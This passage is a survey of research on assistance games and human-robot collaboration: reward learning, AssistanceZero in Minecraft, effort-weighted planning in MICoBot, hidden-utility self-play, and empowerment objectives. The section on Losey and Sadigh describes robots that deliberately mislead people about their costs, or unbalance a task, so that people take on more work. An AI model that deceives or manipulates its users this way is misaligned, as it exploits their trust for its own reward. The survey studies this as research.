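Even if they always have to move at the same time, she can teach the robot her θ if they repeat the job and θ stays the same. In the first round she reaches for what she wants while the robot takes the pan, for an average reward of 4.5. After that the robot knows θ, and they average 7.5 per round. The total is 19.5 over three rounds, the same as with the fixed agreement, and 27 over four rounds, against 26 with the agreement. The best plan for four rounds therefore includes an even chance of a collision in the first one, because the robot learns from a collision that the glass doesn't matter to her.

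The definition allows the person to tell the robot what she wants, since speaking can be one of her actions. Malik and colleagues deliberately rule this out in their cooking task, to reflect how hard it is for people to specify what they want.

### Learning while helping

A designer could have the robot first learn the person's reward from demonstrations and then maximise the learned reward. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that an assistant that learns and maximises the reward together can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

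In the cooking task, the advantage comes from the robot learning while it works. Before it knows which dish the person wants, it can prepare the meat, which she needs in either case. If she prepares bread in the meantime, the robot can add the second slice, and if she prepares a tomato, it can prepare another. A robot that had finished learning before the work began would have to act on its best guess, as the robot with the staples did. The advantage shrinks as the demonstrations become more informative, and it disappears if they reveal θ completely.

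A robot that acts while it learns can also influence what it observes. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, describe a maze in which a person walks to a target that the robot does not know, and the robot can unlock doors for her. The robot commits to a policy first, and she plans her route knowing which doors it will open. The robot learns little about the target if only one route is open, because she takes that route wherever she is going, but it learns more if she can choose between several. They show that the robot can learn the reward efficiently when its policy has a large effect on what happens next. In their experiments, a robot that deliberately varied the mazes estimated the reward much better than standard IRL did.

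### An assistant for building houses

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, most of them with about ten possible values of θ or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. A player and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the player can see the plan of the finished house, which is θ. Both receive 1 for each action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 for each that takes it further away.

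The first attempt to train the assistant used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that improves a policy by trial and error, but it failed. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the player's actions, which the assistant barely controlled. The clearest pattern in this noisy reward was that building lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

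Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the result is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. Such an assistant might get more reward by stopping the player from placing a block and placing it itself, whereas with a shared reward it would gain nothing by doing so.

AssistanceZero, the paper's own method, separates predicting from planning. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. Such a search requires the next state and the reward for each move. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the player does and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to estimate, from the history so far, what the player will do next and which type of block belongs in each location. The search then uses these estimates.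 For example, if there is a 70% chance that a location should be stone, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the chance is below 50%, it is better to wait.

The table gives results for 1,000 houses that were absent from training, with a program that imitates people in the role of the player.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
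|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Once trained, AssistanceZero did just as well using its network without the search. The search therefore seems to matter mainly for learning a good policy.

All of this depends on the simulated player behaving like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models with recordings of five people. Two of the models choose actions only to maximise the reward, three imitate the recordings, and three combine imitation with planning. The table shows both reward maximisers and the best model of each of the other two types. A lower prediction error means the model assigned a higher probability to the actions people took.

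| Human model | Prediction error for people building alone | Share of the house completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| The people themselves | – | 80% |

Everyone was building from a plan, so the reward maximisers had the correct θ, but they still predicted people badly. Knowing a person's reward is therefore not enough to predict how she will act. The imitators predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination of imitation and planning to train their final assistant.

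Real players then tested the assistant. Each player built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and in the other four, in random order, the player built alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. Players needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

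These results show that a robot can help with a goal it has to infer, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. They are weaker evidence about the preferences that make the joint reward hard to define. The reward in this game counts only correct blocks, so θ is a hidden task score, and a player who wanted to build the roof herself would earn nothing extra for doing so. The assistant also learned a best response to a fixed human model, so the person is again part of the environment, as in the hidden-goal MDP.

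### Guarantees for a pair that learns together

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied how well two players can do if neither starts with a plan and both learn by repeating the game. In each round the person sees her current θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her policy π_H chooses an action for each θ, and the assistant's policy π_A chooses a response to each of her actions. The standard of comparison is the pair of fixed policies that would have earned most over all T rounds. With r_t for the reward in round t, the α-assistance regret is

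α × max Σ r_t(π_H, π_A) − Σ (reward actually earned in round t),

where the maximum is over all pairs of policies and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually reaches at least a fraction α of the best possible.

The paper gives learning algorithms for both players that achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets her specify a new policy for the assistant through a sequence of actions, the regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

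With ten values of θ and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ possible pairs of policies, or about 30 billion, which makes the best pair hard to find. Treating the assistant's policy as a menu makes the problem easier. Each item pairs one of the person's actions with the assistant's response to it, and for each θ she picks the item that suits her best. Adding an item tends to help more when the menu is short than when it is long and already covers most of her wishes. Because of these diminishing returns, efficient algorithms can find a menu within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best one.

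No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect. It would mean that randomised programs could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The same limit applies to the simpler problem of choosing a fixed number of fire station sites to cover as many houses as possible. Each site is easy to judge alone, but how much it adds depends on which others are chosen.

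The limit applies to the worst case in large games. In the example of the glass and the pan, 63% of 7.5 is about 4.7, which is less than the 6 that the pair would earn if the robot always took the glass and the person always took the pan. There are only 16 pairs of policies in this example, so a designer can check them all.

In this model, the person's preferences θ may change from round to round, while in the original assistance game θ is fixed. When θ is fixed, the robot accumulates evidence about what she wants. When θ can change every round, knowing what she wanted in one round may be useless in the next. The robot instead learns how to respond to each of her actions, which stays useful even if her preferences change often. For example, it learns to take the glass when she reaches for the pan.

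The guarantee holds for any sequence of preferences that does not depend on what happens in the game. If her preferences can react to earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what any pair can learn. This is a serious restriction for household robots, because people sometimes change their minds after watching how a robot works. The guarantee also requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, so she would have to tell it how satisfied she was each time. She must also follow a learning algorithm that rarely changes its plan.

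### One person who knows what she wants

All these assistance games assume that the person knows θ, although a real person may not always know her own reward. Only the robot can be unsure about θ, so it never has reason to help her find out what she prefers. If she is unsure whether she minds a robot handling the glasses, the model has to treat her hesitation as noise or as evidence about a preference she already has.

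The standard model also assumes only one person. If two people share a kitchen and want different things, the robot has to combine their rewards, for example by adding them up. Each person would then gain if the robot gave more weight to her wishes, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) shows that people may then do better by giving misleading demonstrations. When the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, almost every method of combining the demonstrations gives someone a reason to act strategically. The main exceptions let one person decide or limit the robot to two options. A person has less reason to mislead when the demonstration itself is real work, because she then loses some reward by taking the wrong item.

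Finally, the robot has no reward separate from the person's. In the dishwasher example of Zhao and colleagues, the robot judges that plates are the safest for it to handle because they stand upright. An assistance game can represent this only through the person's reward, for instance by lowering it when a dish breaks. If the designer also wants to limit wear on the robot's arm but the person doesn't care about it, her reward won't account for that wear.

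## Giving the person and the robot reward terms of their own

A designer can account for both the person's wishes and the robot's limits by dividing the reward into a task score, a term for the person and a term for the robot. Some researchers add the person's term to the joint reward, so that the robot works for what she wants as well as for the task. Others keep her reward separate, and the robot uses it only to predict what she will do.

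### Adding the terms together

The first approach gives a composite reward. Zhao and colleagues define it for each step as

R = R_T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) + R_H(s, a_H, s′) + R_R(s, a_R, s′),

where s′ is the state after the step and s, a_H and a_R have the same meaning as in an assistance game. R_T is the task score, R_H is the person's own term and R_R is the robot's. The definition allows other ways of combining the terms, but their experiments use the sum. The person knows all three terms, while the robot knows only the task score and its own term. Neither sees any reward until the job ends, when they learn the total.

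A reward term that belongs to only the person or only the robot works like a cost with the sign reversed. For example, a two-finger gripper has trouble holding bowls and glasses and may drop them, so the robot's own term, R_R, is low for picking one up.

Both partners maximise the same total and only one part of it is hidden, so mathematically this is a kind of assistance game. But the total no longer represents the person's interests alone. The model also assumes that she maximises all of it, including the part about the gripper, which is a strong assumption about someone unloading her own dishwasher.

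The robot's own term can also shift work to the person. In the example of the glass and the pan, the team scored 6 if the robot took the glass and 4 if the person did, plus 5 if the glass mattered to her. If the robot's term subtracts 3 for gripping the glass, having the robot take it is worth only 3. The person should then take it even if she doesn't care about it, because that is worth 4. The robot no longer needs to learn whether she cares, since she should take the glass either way.

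### Learning her term during the job

The robot keeps a belief over candidates for R_H and updates it after each of the person's actions. The update is hard because the two partners act at the same moment, so how good her action is depends on what the robot does. Zhao and colleagues assume that she judges each action optimistically, by the highest composite reward the team could get if the robot made the ideal matching move, and that she is noisily rational in choosing among her actions.

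In practice, their robot uses a cruder rule that only checks whether her action was the best available under each candidate. With the settings in their experiments, one action that fits the first candidate but not the second multiplies the odds of the first by about 2.2, and three such actions multiply them by about 11. The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, given its beliefs about her term and its prediction of her next move.

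A second version of the robot also looks for situations in which her choice will show what she prefers. Suppose three bowls and a cup are left. The robot's own term is 7 for the cup and 4 for a bowl. Hers is either 10 for the cup and 4 for a bowl or the reverse, and the robot doesn't know which. If it takes the cup first, she can only take a bowl, and it learns nothing about her preference. If it takes a bowl, she can choose between the cup and a bowl. When she prefers the cup, the total ends up 3 higher than if the robot had taken it, and when she prefers bowls, the robot can still take the cup on its next turn.

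Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated team clearing up three kinds of object that differed in weight and fragility. The partners had to lift the heavy ones together. The team earned 2 for each object and lost 1 for each step, and the person's own term gave each kind of object a value between 1 and 10. The robot knew these values but not which kind of object each belonged to. The researchers drew 100 random settings, had each team repeat the job six times, and compared the reward in the last round with the best possible reward.

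They used three kinds of simulated person: the optimist, a person who expected the robot to act at random, and a teaching human. A robot built for assistance games, and so designed for a teaching human, did best with that partner. Both of Zhao and colleagues' versions did better with the optimist, as their human model would suggest. The person who expected random actions is a fairer test because none of the robots was designed for her. When she made no mistakes, both versions still reached the best possible reward and beat the alternatives. Looking for informative situations made no significant difference in this task, but it helped consistently in a second game, where one partner had to lure an enemy ship and the other had to shoot it.

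One of the alternatives learned a single reward for the whole team. Five people then worked with all four robots in a pilot study.

| Robot | Share of the best possible reward in the third round |
|---|---|
| Separate terms, looks for informative situations | 86% |
| Separate terms | 72% |
| One undivided reward | 62% |
| Expects a teaching human | 48% |

The study had five participants and no statistical tests, so the order could easily change in a larger one. The comparison with the undivided reward is also a little unfair, because that robot had to learn everything from what it saw, while the robots with separate terms already had the task score, their own term and a shortlist for the person's. The comparison shows that this knowledge is useful, but it doesn't establish that splitting the reward helps.

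A better argument for the split is that separate terms let a new robot reuse what the old one learned about the person. Someone who likes to put away the glasses will probably still like doing it after she gets a robot with a better gripper. A single learned reward would mix her preferences with the old robot's limitations.

The formula leaves out some preferences, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. R_H depends on the person's actions and not on the robot's, so it can express that she likes to handle the glasses but not that she minds the robot touching them. When she leaves the room, the robot may as well put the glasses away if she just likes handling them, but it should leave them where they are if she minds it touching them.

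### Weighing her effort against the robot's

Some own terms can be estimated before the robot has seen the person do anything, and effort is the obvious one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built MICoBot, a household robot that discusses with a person who should do each step of a job. Its planner looks for the division of the remaining steps with the lowest total cost. A step costs

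- t_R if the robot does it, and
- α × t_H / p if the person does it.

Here t_R and t_H are the times the robot and the person are expected to need, p is the probability that she agrees when asked, and α, the human-effort factor, is the value of her time relative to the robot's.

The robot's expected time includes its failures, so this single number covers both speed and reliability. Suppose the robot finishes a step in 30 seconds four times out of five and otherwise gives up after 180 seconds. Its expected time is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 180 = 60 seconds. If the person would need 10 seconds, the choice depends on α and p.

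| Human-effort factor α | Chance that she agrees | Cost of asking her | Cost of the robot doing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| 3 | 90% | 33 | 60 | Ask her |
| 10 | 90% | 111 | 60 | Robot does it |
| 0.3 | 50% | 6 | 60 | Ask her |

Yu and colleagues used both extreme values of α, setting it at 10 in their trials with people and at 0.3 in a simulated illustration, where the simulated person's effort was penalized about a third as much as the robot's. There, the planner first gave all five steps to the person. After she refused once, the planner lowered its estimate of p to 0.25 and moved most of the steps to the robot.

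A language model estimates p from the conversation. In one trial, the estimate fell to 0.05 after the person refused twice and rose to 0.8 after she agreed twice. A "thank you" also raised it. The person can also say which steps she wants. The planner treats these requests as constraints, so they override the costs unless the robot cannot do its share.

The formula's division by p is correct only if every refusal is as much of a burden as the work itself. The formula also doesn't account for someone who always agrees but dislikes the job. Her p is 1, so asking her appears to be the least burdensome choice. The robot can also raise p by arguing. People accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests at first and 86% after negotiation. In one conversation, a participant wanted the robot to cut open a package, but agreed to do it herself after the robot explained that it couldn't use scissors. Persuading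 her was reasonable, since the robot couldn't do the job. But a planner that counts agreement as willingness can't distinguish a person who has changed her mind from one who has given in.

Yu and colleagues tested the robot with 18 people on three jobs: opening a package and pouring its contents into a bowl, assembling a toy car, and packing a gift. Each person also worked with a version in which a language model divided the steps directly.

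| | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished | 78% | 28% |
| Share of steps done by the person | 40% | 18% |
| Person's effort per job | 94 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Participants who preferred it | 78% | 22% |

The language model often gave the robot steps that it couldn't do, such as putting the lid on the gift box. MICoBot asked for more help, and the jobs got done. The extra help doesn't explain the whole difference. Yu and colleagues also compared MICoBot with a robot that gave people the same share of the steps at random. MICoBot did better, even when they assumed that the random robot never fumbled and its partner never refused.

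### Who chooses the weights?

In the trial, MICoBot finished nearly three times as many jobs as the language model but used about four times as much of people's time. The language model had the higher success per second of human effort, 1.19 to 0.83, although it failed every time at two of the three jobs. To say which robot was better overall, somebody has to decide how much of a person's time a finished job is worth.

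This is the scale problem, and every reward that adds up different people's interests has it. A reward has no natural unit. If all the numbers in a person's reward doubled, her best course of action would stay the same, so her choices would not reveal the change. But doubling them can change which action has the highest total once her reward is added to the robot's. The glass is worth 5 points to her, so the robot leaves it to her, because 4 + 5 is more than 6. If a designer had written down the same preference as 1.5 points, the robot would take the glass, because 4 + 1.5 is less than 6.

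The person's choices can determine part of the scale. If she would accept a score of 4 instead of 6 to handle the glass, then handling it is worth at least 2 points to her. Her choices can't determine how many points to deduct for a scratch on the gripper, so someone else has to set that number, perhaps whoever pays for repairs.

Zhao and colleagues draw both partners' own reward terms from the same set of numbers, which assumes that the robot's constraints count for about as much as the person's wishes. Each object adds only 2 to the task score, so these terms make up most of the total. The paper's percentages therefore depend more on who did which job than on how quickly the table was cleared.

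*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on one of these figures. A robot has to deliver a series of objects to places that the user prefers. For each object, it can do the job itself, ask the user to do it, ask her to teach it the skill, or ask where the object should go. The designers set the penalty at 80 for the user doing a job, 10 for the robot doing it and 20 for a question, then varied the penalty for teaching.

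| Cost of teaching one skill | Jobs done by the person, out of 15 | Jobs done by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 13.2 | 1.8 |

The jump occurs because a larger penalty for teaching takes more jobs to offset. Each job the robot takes over saves 80 − 10 = 70. A lesson and a question together carry a penalty of 70 in the first row, which one job offsets, and 220 in the last row, which takes four. The 15 objects were of about seven kinds on average, so few kinds came up four times. Someone who finds teaching tedious might well set its penalty at 200. But if she is only guessing, whether she does two jobs or thirteen depends on that guess.

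Even a well-chosen weight may be applied to the wrong quantity. MICoBot measures effort in seconds, so a minute spent wrapping a present counts as much as a minute spent scrubbing a pan. Yu and colleagues say that a more nuanced definition would be better. People also don't always want less work. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a robot that always split the activities evenly, seven each, with one that let people say which parts they wanted. With the second robot, participants did 8.7 activities on average, and all but two of them preferred it. They said they felt more in control and found the robot more predictable. A planner that penalized every activity the person did would have scored the second robot lower.

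One response is to let the person set the weights in the robot's reward. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) does this in the cooking game Overcooked. The program's reward is the task score plus a bonus or penalty for each of three actions it can take: delivering a dish, putting an onion in a pot and putting soup on a plate. In training, these bonuses and penalties vary at random and the program can see their current values, so it learns how to behave under all of them. The player then sets each one to "discourage" (−1), "neutral" (0) or "encourage" (1). Every delivery earns both the player and the program 1 point. If the player discourages deliveries, the program gets 1 − 1 = 0 for making one itself and 1 when the player makes one, so it leaves deliveries to her.

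People found the program more effective and more enjoyable when they could control it this way. They never had to say what a delivery was worth in points, because they could change the setting and see whether they liked the result. But the designer still chose the three behaviours, and a person who cared about something else had no setting for it.

People can also state their wishes in words. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system in which a person can say that she has a headache, and a language model then raises the penalty for giving her any task that would make it worse. Describing the headache is much easier for her than choosing the size of the penalty, but the language model must then choose it.

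The problem gets harder with more people. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes some planners that weigh completion time against workers' energy use and mental workload, and one line of work that uses a model of each person's fatigue to share out jobs more fairly. The review notes that this requires deciding what counts as a fair division. Jobs may be divided differently depending on whether the aim is to equalise people's hours, their tiredness or their dislike of the work.

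### Keeping the rewards apart

A designer can give the robot the task score and the person a reward of her own, instead of adding the terms together. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* defines this setup as a hidden-utility Markov game, a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R_w, R_t⟩. S, A and P are the states, actions and transition probabilities, R_t is the task score, and R_w is the person's hidden reward, which may include or ignore the task score. A solution to the game is an equilibrium.

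The paper's main example is an Overcooked kitchen with two orders, one for three-onion soup and one for three-tomato soup. The tomatoes are farther away, so the highest-scoring plan is to make only onion soup. When the researchers trained a program by Fictitious Co-Play, the program and all its practice partners learned to make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still fetch tomatoes. The program then ignores what she is doing and drops onions into her pot, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

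The pool needs partners who want something else. The paper's method, hidden-utility self-play, creates them as follows:

1. List events that a player might care about, such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup.
2. Draw a random weight for each event. The partner's reward is the sum of the weights of the events that occur.
3. Train a partner with this reward alongside a robot that maximises the task score.
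4. Repeat this many times and keep the partners that behave most differently from one another.
5. Train the final robot to get the highest task score with partners drawn at random from the pool.

Half of the 36 partners in the final pool do pursue the score. Without them, the program did worse in the most complicated of the three kitchens compared. Leaving in near-duplicates also hurt performance, even though it made the pool larger.

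Because the weights are random, the method needs no data about people. It relies on the paper's lemma that, for any fixed way of acting, some hidden reward would produce it. To construct this reward, the proof assumes that the robot plays its best response to the person. This makes the robot a fixed part of her surroundings, so she faces an ordinary MDP. She also gets a small bonus for varying her actions, so her best policy is to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ is a constant. The values can then be worked out from the probabilities. If she takes a tomato 80% of the time and an onion 20% of the time in a one-step job, the tomato must be worth τ × ln 4, or about 1.4τ, more to her than the onion. In a longer job, the reward for an action is its value minus the value of whatever it leads to.

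The lemma guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but a random draw over a short list of events may not come near it. The lemma also covers only people whose choices depend on the current state of the kitchen, so it doesn't cover someone who gives up on tomatoes after the robot has spoiled two of her soups.

### How well it works

The clearest results come from partners that the researchers programmed by hand and checked against the pool to make sure none matched. With a partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the program trained by hidden-utility self-play scored 278 points, while the three programs that had practised only with score-maximising partners scored between 16 and 23. The hidden-utility program also scored higher with most of the other hand-programmed partners, though usually by much less.

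Sixty people then played with the programs, each in one of five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the programs by how helpful they were, and the new program ranked clearly highest. Next they tried to score as many points as possible. In two simple kitchens, all the programs did about equally well. In a kitchen with several orders and three pots, the new program averaged 383 points and the others between 317 and 324. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only program that added a tomato to a pot that already had some in it. With people who preferred onions, it still scored 340 points, close to the 344 scored by the best of the others.

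Some of this improvement may have little to do with preferences. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that programs fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because they end up in situations that did not occur in training. Training with partners who have strange tastes exposes a program to many unusual situations, so it would help even if real people had no such tastes.

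*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea but changes how the robot adapts. It trains a program on recorded games between partners with hidden event rewards and the best response to each partner. The program learns to use a record of earlier games with a partner to predict what the best response would do next. With a new partner, the record starts empty and fills up as they play, so the program improves over a few games without further training. It did better than hidden-utility self-play in Overcooked and in a football game, and people who played with it preferred it.

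Researchers also test agents with such partners. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) includes them on the grounds that they vary more like human teams than other artificial partners do. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), a test partner in one cooking game may lose 30 points or gain 20 each time it washes plates or delivers a dish. These tests are much harder for an agent than playing with copies of itself, but they cover only the likes and dislikes that the designer thought to list, at strengths the designer chose.

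In all these programs the robot is trained to raise the task score, and it helps with tomato soup only because that scores best with someone who insists on tomatoes. The practice partners have stopped learning by the time the final robot meets them, so it has little chance to discover that some people would switch to onions under pressure. Its apparent respect for people's tastes may depend on its partners having stopped learning.

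### When the robot knows more than she does

If the two rewards differ, a robot that understands the person well can use that understanding against her. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a game in which the robot knows both rewards, while the person knows only her own and tries to infer the robot's from what it does.

In the example, a person and a robot set a table. Both get more reward when there are more plates on the table, and each does better if the other carries them. There are two turns, and on each turn only one partner can carry plates, up to two. Each partner gets a reward of 1 for every plate on the table at the end. Carrying u plates on one turn subtracts 0.2 × u² from the robot's reward or 0.25 × u² from the person's.

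| | Plates the robot brings | Plates the person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the robot's costs | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| She infers them and trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The trick works because the robot misleads the person by bringing a single plate. If carrying u plates subtracts θ × u² from the robot's reward, a second plate adds 1 and subtracts 3θ, so an honest robot brings only one plate if θ is more than 1/3. The trusting person assumes that the robot is honest, so if she starts out believing that θ could be anything from 0 to 1.5, she infers from one plate that it lies between 1/3 and 1. Her best estimate is 2/3, more than three times the true value, and she fetches the next two plates herself.

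The robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. Both the task score and the sum of the two rewards are lower, so a robot that maximised either would carry all the plates. Realising that the robot may be misleading her protects the person only if she also has good reason to think that its costs are low. In that case, one plate doesn't convince her otherwise, and the robot brings all four.

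Losey and Sadigh also tried a milder version with ten people, who balanced a simulated pole on a moving cart together with a robot. Part of the robot's reward was for keeping the person involved. In one condition it unbalanced the pole at the start so that people would take over. People then did more of the work, and the pole stayed upright for less time. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright fell from 5.6 to 3.5, although that was one of its goals. They remained about as confident that they understood the robot.

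Misleading a person can benefit her. In a simulation of two partners pushing a table, the robot began by pulling it the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person to take charge, and both ended up with lower costs than when the robot simply pushed. Losey and Sadigh have in mind uses such as physical rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little exercise. A patient might agree to be misled this way if someone asked her first. The plate-carrying robot uses the same method and differs only in what its designer put in the robot's own reward term.

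### The glass, with the robot moving first

Separate rewards can leave the person worse off even without deception. Suppose her reward is the task score, plus 5 if she handles the glass. The robot knows this and moves first.

| Robot's first move | Her best reply | Task score | Task score plus her own term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the glass | Takes the pan | 6 | 6 |
| Takes the pan | Takes the glass | 4 | 9 |

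A robot that serves only the score takes the glass, because it can count on her to take the pan rather than cause a collision. A robot that serves the sum takes the pan. The first robot predicts her perfectly, and she is worse off because she cares about the score. If she moved first, she would take the glass and either robot would take the pan. The outcome here depends on who moves first only when the rewards are separate.

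The two rewards can also be partly shared. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), a robot's reward is its own goal plus a coefficient times its estimate of the other agent's reward. The robot ignores the other agent if the coefficient is zero, helps if it is positive, and gets in the way if it is negative. If her own term is multiplied by such a coefficient k, the robot leaves her the glass when 4 + 5k is greater than 6, so k must be above 0.4. The scale problem therefore returns whenever the robot gives her reward any weight.

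A designer could still combine the strengths of the two approaches. In hidden-utility self-play, the robot can't see the person's reward, but the designer knows it because she drew the weights for every practice partner. She could therefore train the final robot on the task score plus some fraction of its partner's reward. The robot would meet the same variety of tastes, and it would have a reason to leave someone the glass even when that person would have settled for the pan.

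## Objectives that leave the person's reward out

To include the person's wishes in a reward, a designer has to write down something about them, such as a list of candidate rewards, a weight for her effort or a set of events she might care about. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, point out that a robot can infer the wrong goal if the right one is missing from its list or if people don't choose the way it assumes. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that people may not know their own goals or may change them, and question whether a consistent reward always exists. Some researchers therefore give the robot an objective they can compute without her reward. The robot can try to become certain about the task, increase her influence over what happens, or bring about what she expects.

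### Rewarding the robot for certainty

Woodward and Wood penalize their robot only for the entropy of its belief about the task a person is teaching it. This entropy is −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the robot assigns to task x. It is zero when the robot is certain of the task and highest when the robot considers all tasks equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and two equally likely tasks give 1 bit.

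In the experiment, a person teaches an on-screen robot to put one of three balls at one of four distances from one of the other two. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible tasks, or about 4.6 bits of entropy at the start. The teacher can only press the spacebar to approve of something the robot is doing, without indicating what. The robot can light up a ball, as if to ask about it, or pick it up and slide it around. Every half second it looks 2.5 seconds ahead and chooses the action with the lowest expected total entropy.

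The robot interprets the presses using a model of the teacher that the researchers based on intuition. For example, the model assumes a 0.5% chance at each step that she presses by mistake. In one trial, the teacher pressed by mistake while the robot was lighting the wrong ball. The robot picked up that ball and tried it in various places. As no further presses came, the robot gave a higher and higher probability to a mistake, and after 36 seconds it put the ball down and looked for another.

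Of the 26 participants, 22 were teachers and four secretly controlled the robot in comparison trials. The program identified the right task every time. Teachers rated its intelligence at 8.26 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for the human-controlled robot, which was also faster. The program stopped only when its confidence exceeded 98%, so it usually waited for a second press at the final position, while the human controllers often stopped after one.

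Rewarding the robot for certainty is reasonable while someone is teaching it, but gives it no reason to do anything useful with what it learns. In the example of the glass and the pan, the robot did better on average by taking the pan when both partners had to reach at the same moment. A robot rewarded only for certainty has no reason to prefer the pan, because it sees which item the person reaches for whichever item it takes itself.

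*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a more general version of this point. Suppose a person has one of two goals and reaches it 90% of the time. An observer then learns 0.9 bits about which goal she has. If the controls are crossed, so that pursuing either goal produces the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never reaches her goal.

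The designer also makes value judgements when deciding what the robot should be certain about and how certain it should be. Woodward and Wood's robot has no reason to find out whether the teacher is bored, and its 98% threshold trades her time against the risk of a mistake. For a robot that also has to carry out the tasks, they suggest using the person's own cost function, which is close to an assistance game. A robot's certainty can also determine how much it helps, rather than serve as its objective. In a 12-person cursor study in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), the level of assistance averaged about 0.28 while the user's goal was unclear and rose to about 0.74 as the system became more confident.

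### Increasing the person's influence

Empowerment measures how strongly a person's actions influence which future states come about. It is the mutual information between her action A and a future state S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the entropy of the future state, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once we know her action. If she chooses at random between four doors that lead to four different rooms, her empowerment is 2 bits. If the doors are locked, her empowerment is 0 because she stays where she is. It is also 0 if each door leads to a random room, because knowing her choice doesn't help predict where she will end up. The original measure, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the highest value over all the ways she could choose her actions.

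Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that infers goals guesses B and opens the wrong one. A robot that increases her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. The robot's reward is

R = R_original + c × (her empowerment),

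where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions. The designer chooses the weight c, so this reward has the same scale problem as a composite reward.

They compared the two approaches in a grid where the robot can move the heavy blocks that surround a simulated person. The table shows the results when she starts in the centre. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

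| Robot | Person reaches her goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every space as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

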